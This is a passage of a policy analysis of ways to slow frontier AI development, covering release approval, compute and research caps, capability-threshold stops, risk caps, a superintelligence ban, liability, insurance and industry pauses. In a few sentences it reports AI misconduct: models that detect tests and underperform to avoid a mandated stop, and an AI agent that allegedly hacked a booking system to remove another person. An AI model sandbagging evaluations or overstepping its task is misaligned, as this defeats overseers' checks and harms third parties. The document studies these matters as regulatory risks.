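Requiring approval before release also gives a company a reason to withhold its best model. It can use that model for its own research and sell a weaker one that gets approved more easily. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the restricted consumer version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Approval rules could make such arrangements normal, and the public would know less about how far development had gone.

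Government oversight could improve at the same time. Officials who test a model before release learn things they wouldn't find in a company's own summary, and may learn them sooner. But the June order ties its 30 days of access to a planned release, so reviewers may never see a model that a company never plans to release. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders argued that lawmakers and the public have no meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do, and asked for more testing before companies use them internally. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, because its evaluators would test models before the company itself could deploy them.

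Testing before internal use would also slow AI development more than testing before release. A company that had to wait a month before using a new model for research would have to do that month's research without it. Evaluators would have to decide what counts as internal use, since companies test and use a model throughout training.

### Close rivals in the queue

Suppose three companies finish equally good models on the same day, and the regulator can review only one at a time, for four weeks each. The first company can sell after four weeks, the second after eight and the third after twelve. If better models replace all three after 20 weeks, the earlier example gives:

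| Place in the queue | Weeks sold at the frontier | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | $8.0 billion |
| Second | 12 | $6.4 billion |
| Third | 8 | $4.8 billion |

Being reviewed first instead of third is worth $3.2 billion to a company, even though the companies' models are the same. The true difference could be larger, because customers who sign up with the first company may stay there. A clear leader would care much less about its place in the queue, since nobody else would have a comparable model to sell while it waited.

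If the regulator reviewed models in the order they arrived, companies would have an incentive to submit them before finishing their own testing. Moving models that fail review to the back of the queue would discourage this. The regulator could also review rival models at the same time, or clear them all for release on the same date, though a common date would make the first company wait for the slowest review.

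A review that treats close rivals equally has the important advantage of reducing the penalty for caution. In the example, a company that voluntarily tests for four weeks loses $1.6 billion, but it loses only $20 million if its rivals have to do the same. A company that thinks 13 weeks are necessary still loses $3.6 billion by testing for the other nine. The review also doesn't help a company that wants to train its next model more slowly, because its rivals can train at full speed while they wait for approval.

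The review can also make safety work profitable. If a model that fails has to wait while rivals sell theirs, good safety work gets a company to market sooner. Close rivals have the most to gain from passing the first time, which also gives them the strongest incentive to learn how to pass a weak test without making the model any safer.

### Capacity, tests and political misuse

The regulator might not be able to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposal to require approval before release would bind developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to handle every frontier release. If five developers each submit a model every two months, the center will receive 30 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, it will have two or three under review at a time on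 average, but releases tend to cluster, as they did in July, so it will sometimes have more.

Testing models before release seems manageable for a well-funded agency. The institute notes that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, and might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that doesn't exist yet. The government would have to hire people with the skills the companies want, probably for much less pay. It would also need enough computing power to test models that spend a long time on each task.

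Nobody has agreed on what a model has to pass, which is a harder problem. Bailey argued in July that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risk from frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built for either job. The June order supplies one test, for hacking, but it is classified. Secrecy makes the test harder to game but keeps outside researchers from checking whether the threshold makes sense.

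Vague tests are more harmful under a licensing system, because an unclear result keeps the model off the market. Limiting the review to a few specific risks, as Amodei suggests, would make it easier. The law could also require the company to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is below a stated level, and let independent experts challenge it. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best, but officials would still have to judge the argument. If they approved a model on weak evidence, customers might trust it more than they should.

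The objection with the clearest evidence is that a president could misuse approval power for political ends, favoring companies that supported him or punishing ones that didn't. Private calls helped block an executive order in May, and one apparently helped take Fable 5 off the market in June. The risk is greater when rivals are close, because even without a ban, a delay of a few weeks could change which company leads the market.

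However, all of this happened without an approval law. The government acted through a private letter, using powers that Congress had written to regulate exports. A law with published criteria, written reasons, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal could leave less room for favoritism than the current arrangement. But it would also give a hostile administration a much clearer power to stop a release, so the protections would have to work in practice.

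Anthropic's draft relies on a court to prevent misuse, but a dangerous model could stay on the market while the court heard the case. A compromise would let the Commerce Department block a model immediately for two weeks and require a court's agreement for anything longer. In the earlier example, a mistaken two-week block would cost the company $800 million, or 40% of its profit on the model. A loss that serious might justify compensation if the government had acted without good evidence.

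## Legal limits on the speed of development

A speed limit restricts development itself, whereas a rule requiring approval before release lets a company train its next model as fast as it can. None of the disclosure laws contains a speed limit, but researchers and lawmakers have proposed several kinds, which differ mainly in what a regulator would have to measure.

| Limit | What the regulator measures | Who could check |
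|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Operations used to train one model | The regulator, using records from the company and its chip or cloud suppliers |
| Cap on research share | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | Auditors with access to data centers |
| Stop at a capability threshold | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | Outside evaluators |
| Risk cap | Estimated probability of a catastrophe | Independent assessors, then the regulator |
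| Limit on automated research | How much AI research runs without human direction | Evaluators inside the company |
| Ban on superintelligence | Whether a system outperforms people | A new federal department |

### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed number of operations. It is probably the easiest limit to check, because a large training run needs many chips. For example, a company with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A regulator who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could tell roughly whether the company had broken the cap, even without seeing the model.

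Companies could stay under the cap and still make progress. They could train several specialized models just below the limit and have them work together. They could also give a model more computing power when it answers questions, as OpenAI did with o1. A cap on training wouldn't cover that additional computing power.

The cap also loosens every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a fixed cap loosens by a factor of:

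2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8 a year

| Compute needed halves every | Loosening in one year | Time until a 10²⁵ cap allows what takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 47 months |

Epoch based this estimate on language models released up to 2023. Companies now use AI in their own research, so the current rate may well be faster. Even at the central estimate, a regulator would have to lower the cap by about 65% a year to keep the best permitted model from improving. After a few years the cap would apply to universities and small companies as well as to frontier developers.

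### Caps on the research share

A company that obeys a cap on single training runs can still use most of its chips for research. Gan therefore studies a limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. That share is 50% when the three companies in his analysis race.

Halving that share to 25% moves the end of the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1. One reason is that research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so half the computing power still gives 71% of the pace. The other is that computing power keeps doubling, so after six months a company limited to 25% has as much for research as it would have had at 50% when the period began.

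With Gan's numbers, the length of the period in months, T, follows from the research share:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% ÷ research share)

| Research share at every company | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 22.1 | about 66% |
| 10% | 28.2 | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 66% is an estimate that assumes the value of a month of delay falls steadily between the 18-month and 28-month paths. The 7.7% row is Gan's estimate of how much a common rule could achieve if it could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months. Companies would have to cut their research share by 85% to produce that delay, and the chance of catastrophe would still be close to 50%.

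Freezing companies' computing power would slow development more than most of these caps. If each company kept the computing power it started with and still used half of it for research, Gan's equations imply a takeoff period of almost 32 months. A U.S. Senate bill from March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targets the data centers that make growth in computing power possible. A moratorium would also limit the computing power available to customers and safety researchers, and companies could keep adding computing power for a while by putting faster chips into existing buildings.

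The share of computing power a company uses for research would be much harder to audit than a single training run, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night. Companies could also disguise research as other work, since training a model to do a customer's accounting may improve its general reasoning, and so may some safety research. If a company under the 7.7% cap used another 5% of its computing power for research and reported it as serving customers, it would finish in about 26.5 months instead of 30, cancelling more than a quarter of the delay.

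A regulator could instead require a minimum share of companies' resources to go to safety research, which companies might resist less. In Gan's model, raising that share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Companies offset part of the benefit by racing faster, putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research, because safer development makes speed less risky for them. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of their decision, so real companies would probably put less into capability research.

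### A required stop at a capability threshold

A law could let companies develop at any speed until a model showed a dangerous ability, and then require them to stop. Several companies have promised something like this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes 2025 promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they couldn't make their systems safe. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web. Sanders's office argued on September 3 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its word, but the office overlooked OpenAI's short, partial pause in August.

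A legal threshold would have the advantage of applying to rivals too. It would also impose the delay when most of the danger occurs in Gan's model. Companies in the model take about 15 months to make the first half of the takeoff period's capability gains and only 3 months to make the rest, with three quarters of the hazard falling in those last 3 months.

Stopping late also delays development more than stopping early. Under Gan's equations, a company that stops for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period finishes only about 5 months late. Its computing power quadruples during the stop, so it makes up most of the lost time. A 12-month stop at the halfway point delays it by almost 11 months, because there is less work left for the extra computing power to speed up.

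However, the regulator might miss the right moment. An evaluator who tested models every three months might test only once during the most dangerous period. The results could also be too imprecise to act on. If the law had required a stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been too wide to rule out that the model had already passed that limit.

Companies could avoid a stop by skipping the tests most likely to trigger one, or by training a model to do badly on them. The model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Evaluators could make evasion harder by choosing the tests themselves.

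The law would also have to set a condition for resuming development. Without one, a stop could become a permanent ban, or it could end early under pressure from companies. Models already built would remain in use during the stop, so some of the danger would continue.

### A maximum permitted risk

A risk cap would limit the danger directly. Each company would submit a safety case for its plans, and independent assessors would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The company could proceed only if the estimate was below a legal maximum. The AI Futures Project guesses that this kind of limit could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

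Unlike a compute cap, a risk cap would reward safety work, because a company that learned to control its models better could develop them faster. The cap also wouldn't need to change each time researchers found a more efficient way to train models.

The regulator would have to decide whose risk to count. If three companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is:

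1 − 0.9³ = 27%

With five companies it is 41%. A monthly maximum can mislead in a similar way. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year, but about 50% over the 69 months of Gan's slowest path. The regulator would therefore need to set a limit on total risk for the whole industry over the whole period, and divide it among the companies. Close rivals would fight over the division, since a larger share would let a company move faster.

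Nobody can measure such a probability directly. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials, but only under similar conditions. The rest of the safety case must rest on argument and judgment. Experts disagree so much about the risk that, under a 10% cap, the choice of assessor could determine whether a company may continue.

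The regulator could assign the assessors, so that companies couldn't pick optimistic ones, and combine several estimates so that no single assessor decided the result. Even then, the cap would fail if every assessor had the same blind spot.

### Limits on AI systems doing AI research

Frontier developers increasingly use AI to improve AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of their employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined their argument in August. It describes two possible dangers of automated research: known risks could arrive sooner, and people could lose track of what AI systems were building.

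Anthropic's models already outperform people at speeding up the training of AI models within a fixed time. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. METR, using a simple forecast, expects AI to do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether automation has sped up progress so far. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests show a new, faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

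Limiting automation could slow development a great deal. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning, because the models doing the research are better. If a rule held research productivity at its starting level, the period in his model would last about 30 months instead of 18. The 7.7% cap would have the same effect, but under this rule companies could still devote half of their computing power to research. A real rule would achieve less, since companies would still get some help from better models.

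Such a rule could require a person to approve each experiment, or limit how much computing power AI agents can use for research without supervision. An evaluator inside the company could check its logs, but would struggle to judge whether the supervision was real, because a researcher could formally comply by approving 200 experiments a day without reading them. A company could also describe AI research as ordinary software engineering, since improving the code that trains a model is both.

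### The SAFE AI Act's power over growth

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the pace of development and automated research, according to Hashim and colleagues. The discussion draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. These inputs could include computing power, so the center might be able to impose several of the limits above without another law. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

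A direct limit on capability growth would be hard to apply because models improve in jumps. Suppose the center allowed task length to double every six months, compared with every 3.6 months now. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the limit would have allowed an increase of about a third, but the estimated task length more than doubled. The center could average growth over a year to allow for such jumps, but a company could then make a whole year's permitted progress in one release.

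The bill has an 18-month delay, so its growth limits would not start until July 2028 even if Congress passed it by January 3, 2027. Companies may have fully automated their research by then. The Commerce secretary could use emergency power to stop one dangerous project sooner, but not to set a slower pace for everyone.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence in the United States. The ban would cover systems that outperform people at most mental tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out an effort to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

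The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from before they introduced the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An executive who could ignore a $3 million fine would take the threat of prison much more seriously.

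Deciding which systems count as superintelligent would be difficult. The earlier summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and a regulator could have argued that some current models qualified. IFP reports that today's models already answer questions about complex laboratory work much better than virologists do. The bill Sanders and Casar introduced requires a system to beat people at most things, but there is no agreed list of those things. A company might stay legal by building a system that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at enough other tasks. The department might still be able to ban that system as a threat to humanity, but it would have to judge the danger before the company finished training.

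The length of the pause is also uncertain. Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and issuing weak rules. As training became more efficient during the pause, companies could build increasingly capable models below the 10²⁵ threshold.

Some employees of frontier developers support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

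Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the bill goes too far because its ban would be both permanent and unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years. Sanders and Casar partly address his objection by making it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would not depend on those agreements.

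Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in the current Republican Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Like the bills on release approval, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### What has to exist before a speed limit can work

IFP argues that the government should first identify which kinds of automated research would likely pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research, to protecting society against misuse, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. IFP doesn't propose an immediate slowdown, and progress under this plan could still be much faster than it is now.

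Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are about building the means to do this:

- **Information:** Companies would publish what they know about how far they have automated research. Congress would require them to report on the risks and on incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.
- **Staff and money:** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get at least $84 million a year and could advise companies and senior officials directly.
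- **Guidelines:** The center would work out how companies should manage a sudden acceleration in their models' capabilities.
- **Verification:** The center and the industry would run a consortium to develop ways of checking how companies use their chips. It would set up test equipment, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center.
- **Research and intelligence:** The defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund work on verification, while intelligence agencies would learn to monitor computing power without a developer's cooperation.
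- **Protection:** Government agencies would invest in defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats.

Work on verification matters most for a cap on the research share, since a regulator can't enforce one without knowing what the chips are being used for. It would help with limits on automated research for the same reason. A cap on single training runs needs much less new technology, which may be why lawmakers keep choosing compute thresholds despite their faults.

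IFP chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger turned out to be small, and that shouldn't penalize careful companies or create an agency that a government could easily misuse. The plan's weakness is that if the government waits for a warning sign before deciding what to do, companies may pass the threshold while officials are still writing the rules. IFP itself asks how much time policymakers would have to choose a response if progress stayed exponential.

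### Objections to slowing down

One objection is that development would speed up sharply when a limit ended. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year even while a company is stopped. A company that stopped for 12 months at the halfway point would finish the second half in about a month and a half instead of three months. That would give people outside the company half as long to notice a problem and respond.

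In Gan's calculation, the jump doesn't cancel the benefit of the stop, because safety researchers keep what they learned during it. He also assumes that passing through a capability level faster doesn't raise the hazard at that level. This makes the stop look better than it should if society needs time to prepare for new capabilities. A regulator could lift the limit in stages rather than all at once. After a year's stop, a company would have four times as much computing power, so a research share of 12.5% would restore the pace it previously reached with 50%. The regulator could then raise the cap gradually as evaluators gained confidence in the models.

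Others object that slower development would delay medical and economic benefits. IFP says that governments should therefore not decide lightly to slow AI down. But a limit on research leaves more computing power for other uses. Under Gan's 7.7% cap, the share available to serve customers would rise from 45% to about 87%. More people could use existing models, and scientists could build specialized tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. These uses would not fully replace what a stronger model could have done, so a long delay would still mean losing real benefits.

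Critics can also object that lawmakers would base the limit on the wrong measure. In August, IFP cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. By November, METR's estimate was 3.6 months, so a law that fixed a number in August would already have been out of date.

The SAFE AI Act lets an agency choose the measure and change it later, so the law itself doesn't fix a number. The agency could combine measures, such as using training compute to decide which companies to inspect and test results to decide when they must slow down. A company would then have to evade both. But an agency with that much freedom could also set a limit that suits a favored company. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to apply each limit to every developer above the same threshold and to review the limits every few months.

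## Liability, taxes and profit sharing

A government could change what companies gain or lose by going faster, instead of imposing a speed limit. In Gan's model this has a large effect, because most of the pressure to race comes from competition for the prize. Halving the advantage of arriving first lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 29.4, and removing the advantage lengthens it to 55.

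Profit sharing and open publication reduce the reward for beating a rival, so they have little effect on a company without close rivals. Liability, insurance and support for safety research change how likely a company is to have accidents or how much it pays for them, so they can work with or without close rivals. Other industries have long experience with liability and insurance, but the case that any of these policies would slow AI development rests on untested theory.

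### Liability for harm to others

Under current American law, someone harmed by an AI system would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm however careful it was. Negligence is hard to prove while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

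Under a negligence rule, a company that follows accepted practice owes nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has little reason to slow down further. Strict liability gives it more reason to slow down, because it must pay for that harm even if it was careful, and each further reduction in risk lowers the damages it can expect to pay.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This could cover an Australian case, described by Axios, in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. It would probably also cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. It is less clear that the clause would apply if a user deliberately told a model to attack someone.

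Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. An EU directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, proposes strict liability only for catastrophes. These include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A victim could recover the whole loss from any frontier developer that helped build the model, and that developer would have to seek contributions from the others. A company that released an open-weight model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes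 for five years. The bill would cancel contracts that pass the liability on to customers.

Critics of strict liability say it would hold back innovation. LawAI, a legal research institute, replied in a commentary on California's SB 1047 that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is weaker if customers and the public get much of a model's benefit, because a developer that paid for all the harm could lose money on a useful model.

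Liability can also discourage disclosure, since a company's internal test results may become evidence against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This exchange could improve oversight, but it would remove a financial reason to slow down.

### Losses too large to pay

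A company can't pay more than it is worth. If an AI catastrophe did $14 trillion of damage, OpenAI could pay for at most a tenth of it at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking. A company worth $14 billion could pay for at most a thousandth, so it would have even less reason to prevent the catastrophe.

Liability adds nothing in Gan's model, because a catastrophe wipes out the value of every company and leaves courts nothing to collect. A company would take into account the losses it imposes on its rivals only if it had to pay for them beforehand.

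Courts could charge companies for near misses. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Suppose a break-in does $10 million of damage, but one in a thousand such break-ins would lead to a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is:

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

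A large developer could pay that, and would have a strong reason to prevent the next break-in. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and if it estimated one in a million instead, the charge would be only $10 million.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would replace part of a company's possible future loss with an annual premium. The insurer could inspect companies' safeguards, charge careful companies less and refuse to cover dangerous projects. It might also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because it would lose money on accidents. An insurer with access to company records could also improve oversight if the law required it to share what it learned with a regulator.

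Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples of both effects in other industries. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread better practices. Others have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout concludes that frontier AI needs an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks. He would have a few major developers share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut its prices to compete. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so close rivals would have a reason to check on each other. Trout works for an AI insurance company,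 which could benefit from such a requirement.

Frontier AI developers may struggle to find insurers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build an AI insurance market in order to speed up adoption. A strict insurance requirement would amount to a ban on development if no insurer would cover a frontier developer. Insurance could instead make development faster if the government subsidized the premiums.

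Insurance premiums may also be too small to persuade companies to delay for long. If a company had $100 billion of cover and a 10% chance each year of an accident that used all of it, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. Eliminating the risk would save the company only about a quarter of the $38.5 billion that a month's delay would cost on Gan's numbers. The premium would therefore give it good reason to improve safeguards, but little reason to delay if that meant falling behind a rival.

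Trout's nuclear-inspired proposal limits a developer's liability, which makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the largest losses uncovered. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government program for those losses. Each developer would pay a fee based on how dangerous surveyed experts thought its work was, and the fees would help fund safety research. Nobody could pay compensation after human extinction, but the fee would make developers pay for the danger in advance. The fee would depend on the same uncertain estimates as a legal cap on risk, but an error would result in the wrong fee rather than a wrongly halted project.

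### Sharing the prize

In Gan's model, the pressure to race depends on the product of k, the advantage of arriving early, and the prize's share of the industry's value, so halving either one has the same effect. A regulator might lower k by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model, or reduce the prize by making the winner share it.

If the prize were three quarters of the industry's value instead of half, the three companies would put 95% of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81%. If the prize were one quarter, they would put 8.4% into research, and the probability would be 49%.

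The winner could bring the prize down to one quarter by dividing half of it equally among the three companies. If it gave the money to charity instead, it would have to give away two thirds to get the same result, because the losing companies would receive nothing. This assumes the companies don't care about the charity. A tax that took two thirds of the prize would have the same effect and wouldn't need the companies' consent. However, an ordinary tax on all profits wouldn't slow the race, because it reduces what winners and losers earn in the same proportion.

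*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether companies would voluntarily adopt a windfall clause, a promise to donate a large part of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. In the model, each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the company down, so its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest company wins, and its s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

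A company's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e measures how much the company minds losing. Suppose the leader's capability is ahead by a gap of g. The other company can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − g, which gives it a payoff of about s − g. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader stays in front only if the rival does at least as well by losing:

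(1 − e)s ≥ s − g, which means s ≤ g ÷ e

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The clause helps because a company that cares about the good causes minds losing less when the winner has to donate to them. The table assumes that a company minds a donation half as much as a rival's win.

| Gap | Chance of avoiding disaster without a clause | Smallest pledge that prevents disaster | Leader's payoff without the clause | With the clause |
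|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 84% of the prize | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 67% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | None needed | 1.00 | No gain |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader gives away two thirds of the prize and still doubles its payoff, because it no longer risks losing everything in a disaster. The rival's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.67. The closer the companies are, the more both gain. A leader with a gap of 0.5 is already safe, so pledging two thirds would only reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.83.

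Companies could also sign before they know who will lead, but they would then have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee safety. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies would still agree if they thought donating the prize was at most about 40% as bad as a disaster.

Any competitor can block the clause by refusing to sign it. Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to back out later, except for one that has pulled far ahead. Such a company might also be powerful enough to obstruct a court that tried to collect. They also make the optimistic assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a reckless company that was losing could cause one too, the leader's caution would achieve less.

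### Taxes on computing power and subsidies for safety

A tax on computing power would make development more expensive, but it could also make safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Three numbers determine what a tax does: α, which measures how much computing power improves safety; β, which measures how much it improves performance; and θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company multiplies all its computing power by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

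c^(α − θβ)

A higher price therefore makes identical companies safer only if θβ exceeds α. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company has a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster. If a tax makes it halve its computing power without changing how it divides the rest, that chance rises to about 78% when θ is 1.5, but falls to about 72% when θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Taxing only the computing power used for capability research would avoid this problem, but it would need the same difficult audits as a cap on the research share.

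Jensen and colleagues also study subsidizing one company's computing power. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the company can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, since the company may use it mainly to compete harder. Subsidizing a company that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. A government would have to judge correctly how seriously each company takes safety, and then spend enough to give one a clear lead. These results come from numerical solutions to a model in which rivals can't leave the market.

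Public money could instead pay for safety research that every company can use. In Gan's model, making each month of safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed. But they would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit would be lost.

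### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that the companies would stop racing if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. Each company's research would then advance all three equally, so none could get ahead, and the order of arrival would no longer affect who won the prize.

Publication would also make each company take account of the whole industry's danger. If one of three companies did more research, it would bring everyone's arrival forward and add hazard, each by a third as much as if all three did more. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the company would weigh them as the three would under a common rule. The takeoff period would therefore last the same 69 months, and the companies would have no reason to hurry even though they were as close as rivals can be.

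In practice, publication falls short of this. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's value of k, a six-month head start raises a company's chance of winning the prize against two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 44%. A company may also get ahead by keeping some research private. Releasing a model's parameters wouldn't solve this, since the company could still hide how it trained the model and what it had learned since. A regulator would have to search for unpublished research, and reports on how much computing power goes to safety wouldn't reveal it.

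Gan does not account for foreign rivals, who would also see the published findings. If they kept their own findings private, they could pull ahead by building on everything the American companies published, and the contest would resume.

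## Joint slowdowns by companies and competition law

In Gan's model, all three companies would gain by agreeing to slow down together. In 2026, several real companies asked for a way to do this. Competition law was an obstacle because it usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In an essay on June 4, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or briefly pause frontier development together. According to Quartz (2026), the essay was written by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. They warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors without human help.

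Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front. For a joint pause, several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and each check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

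Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

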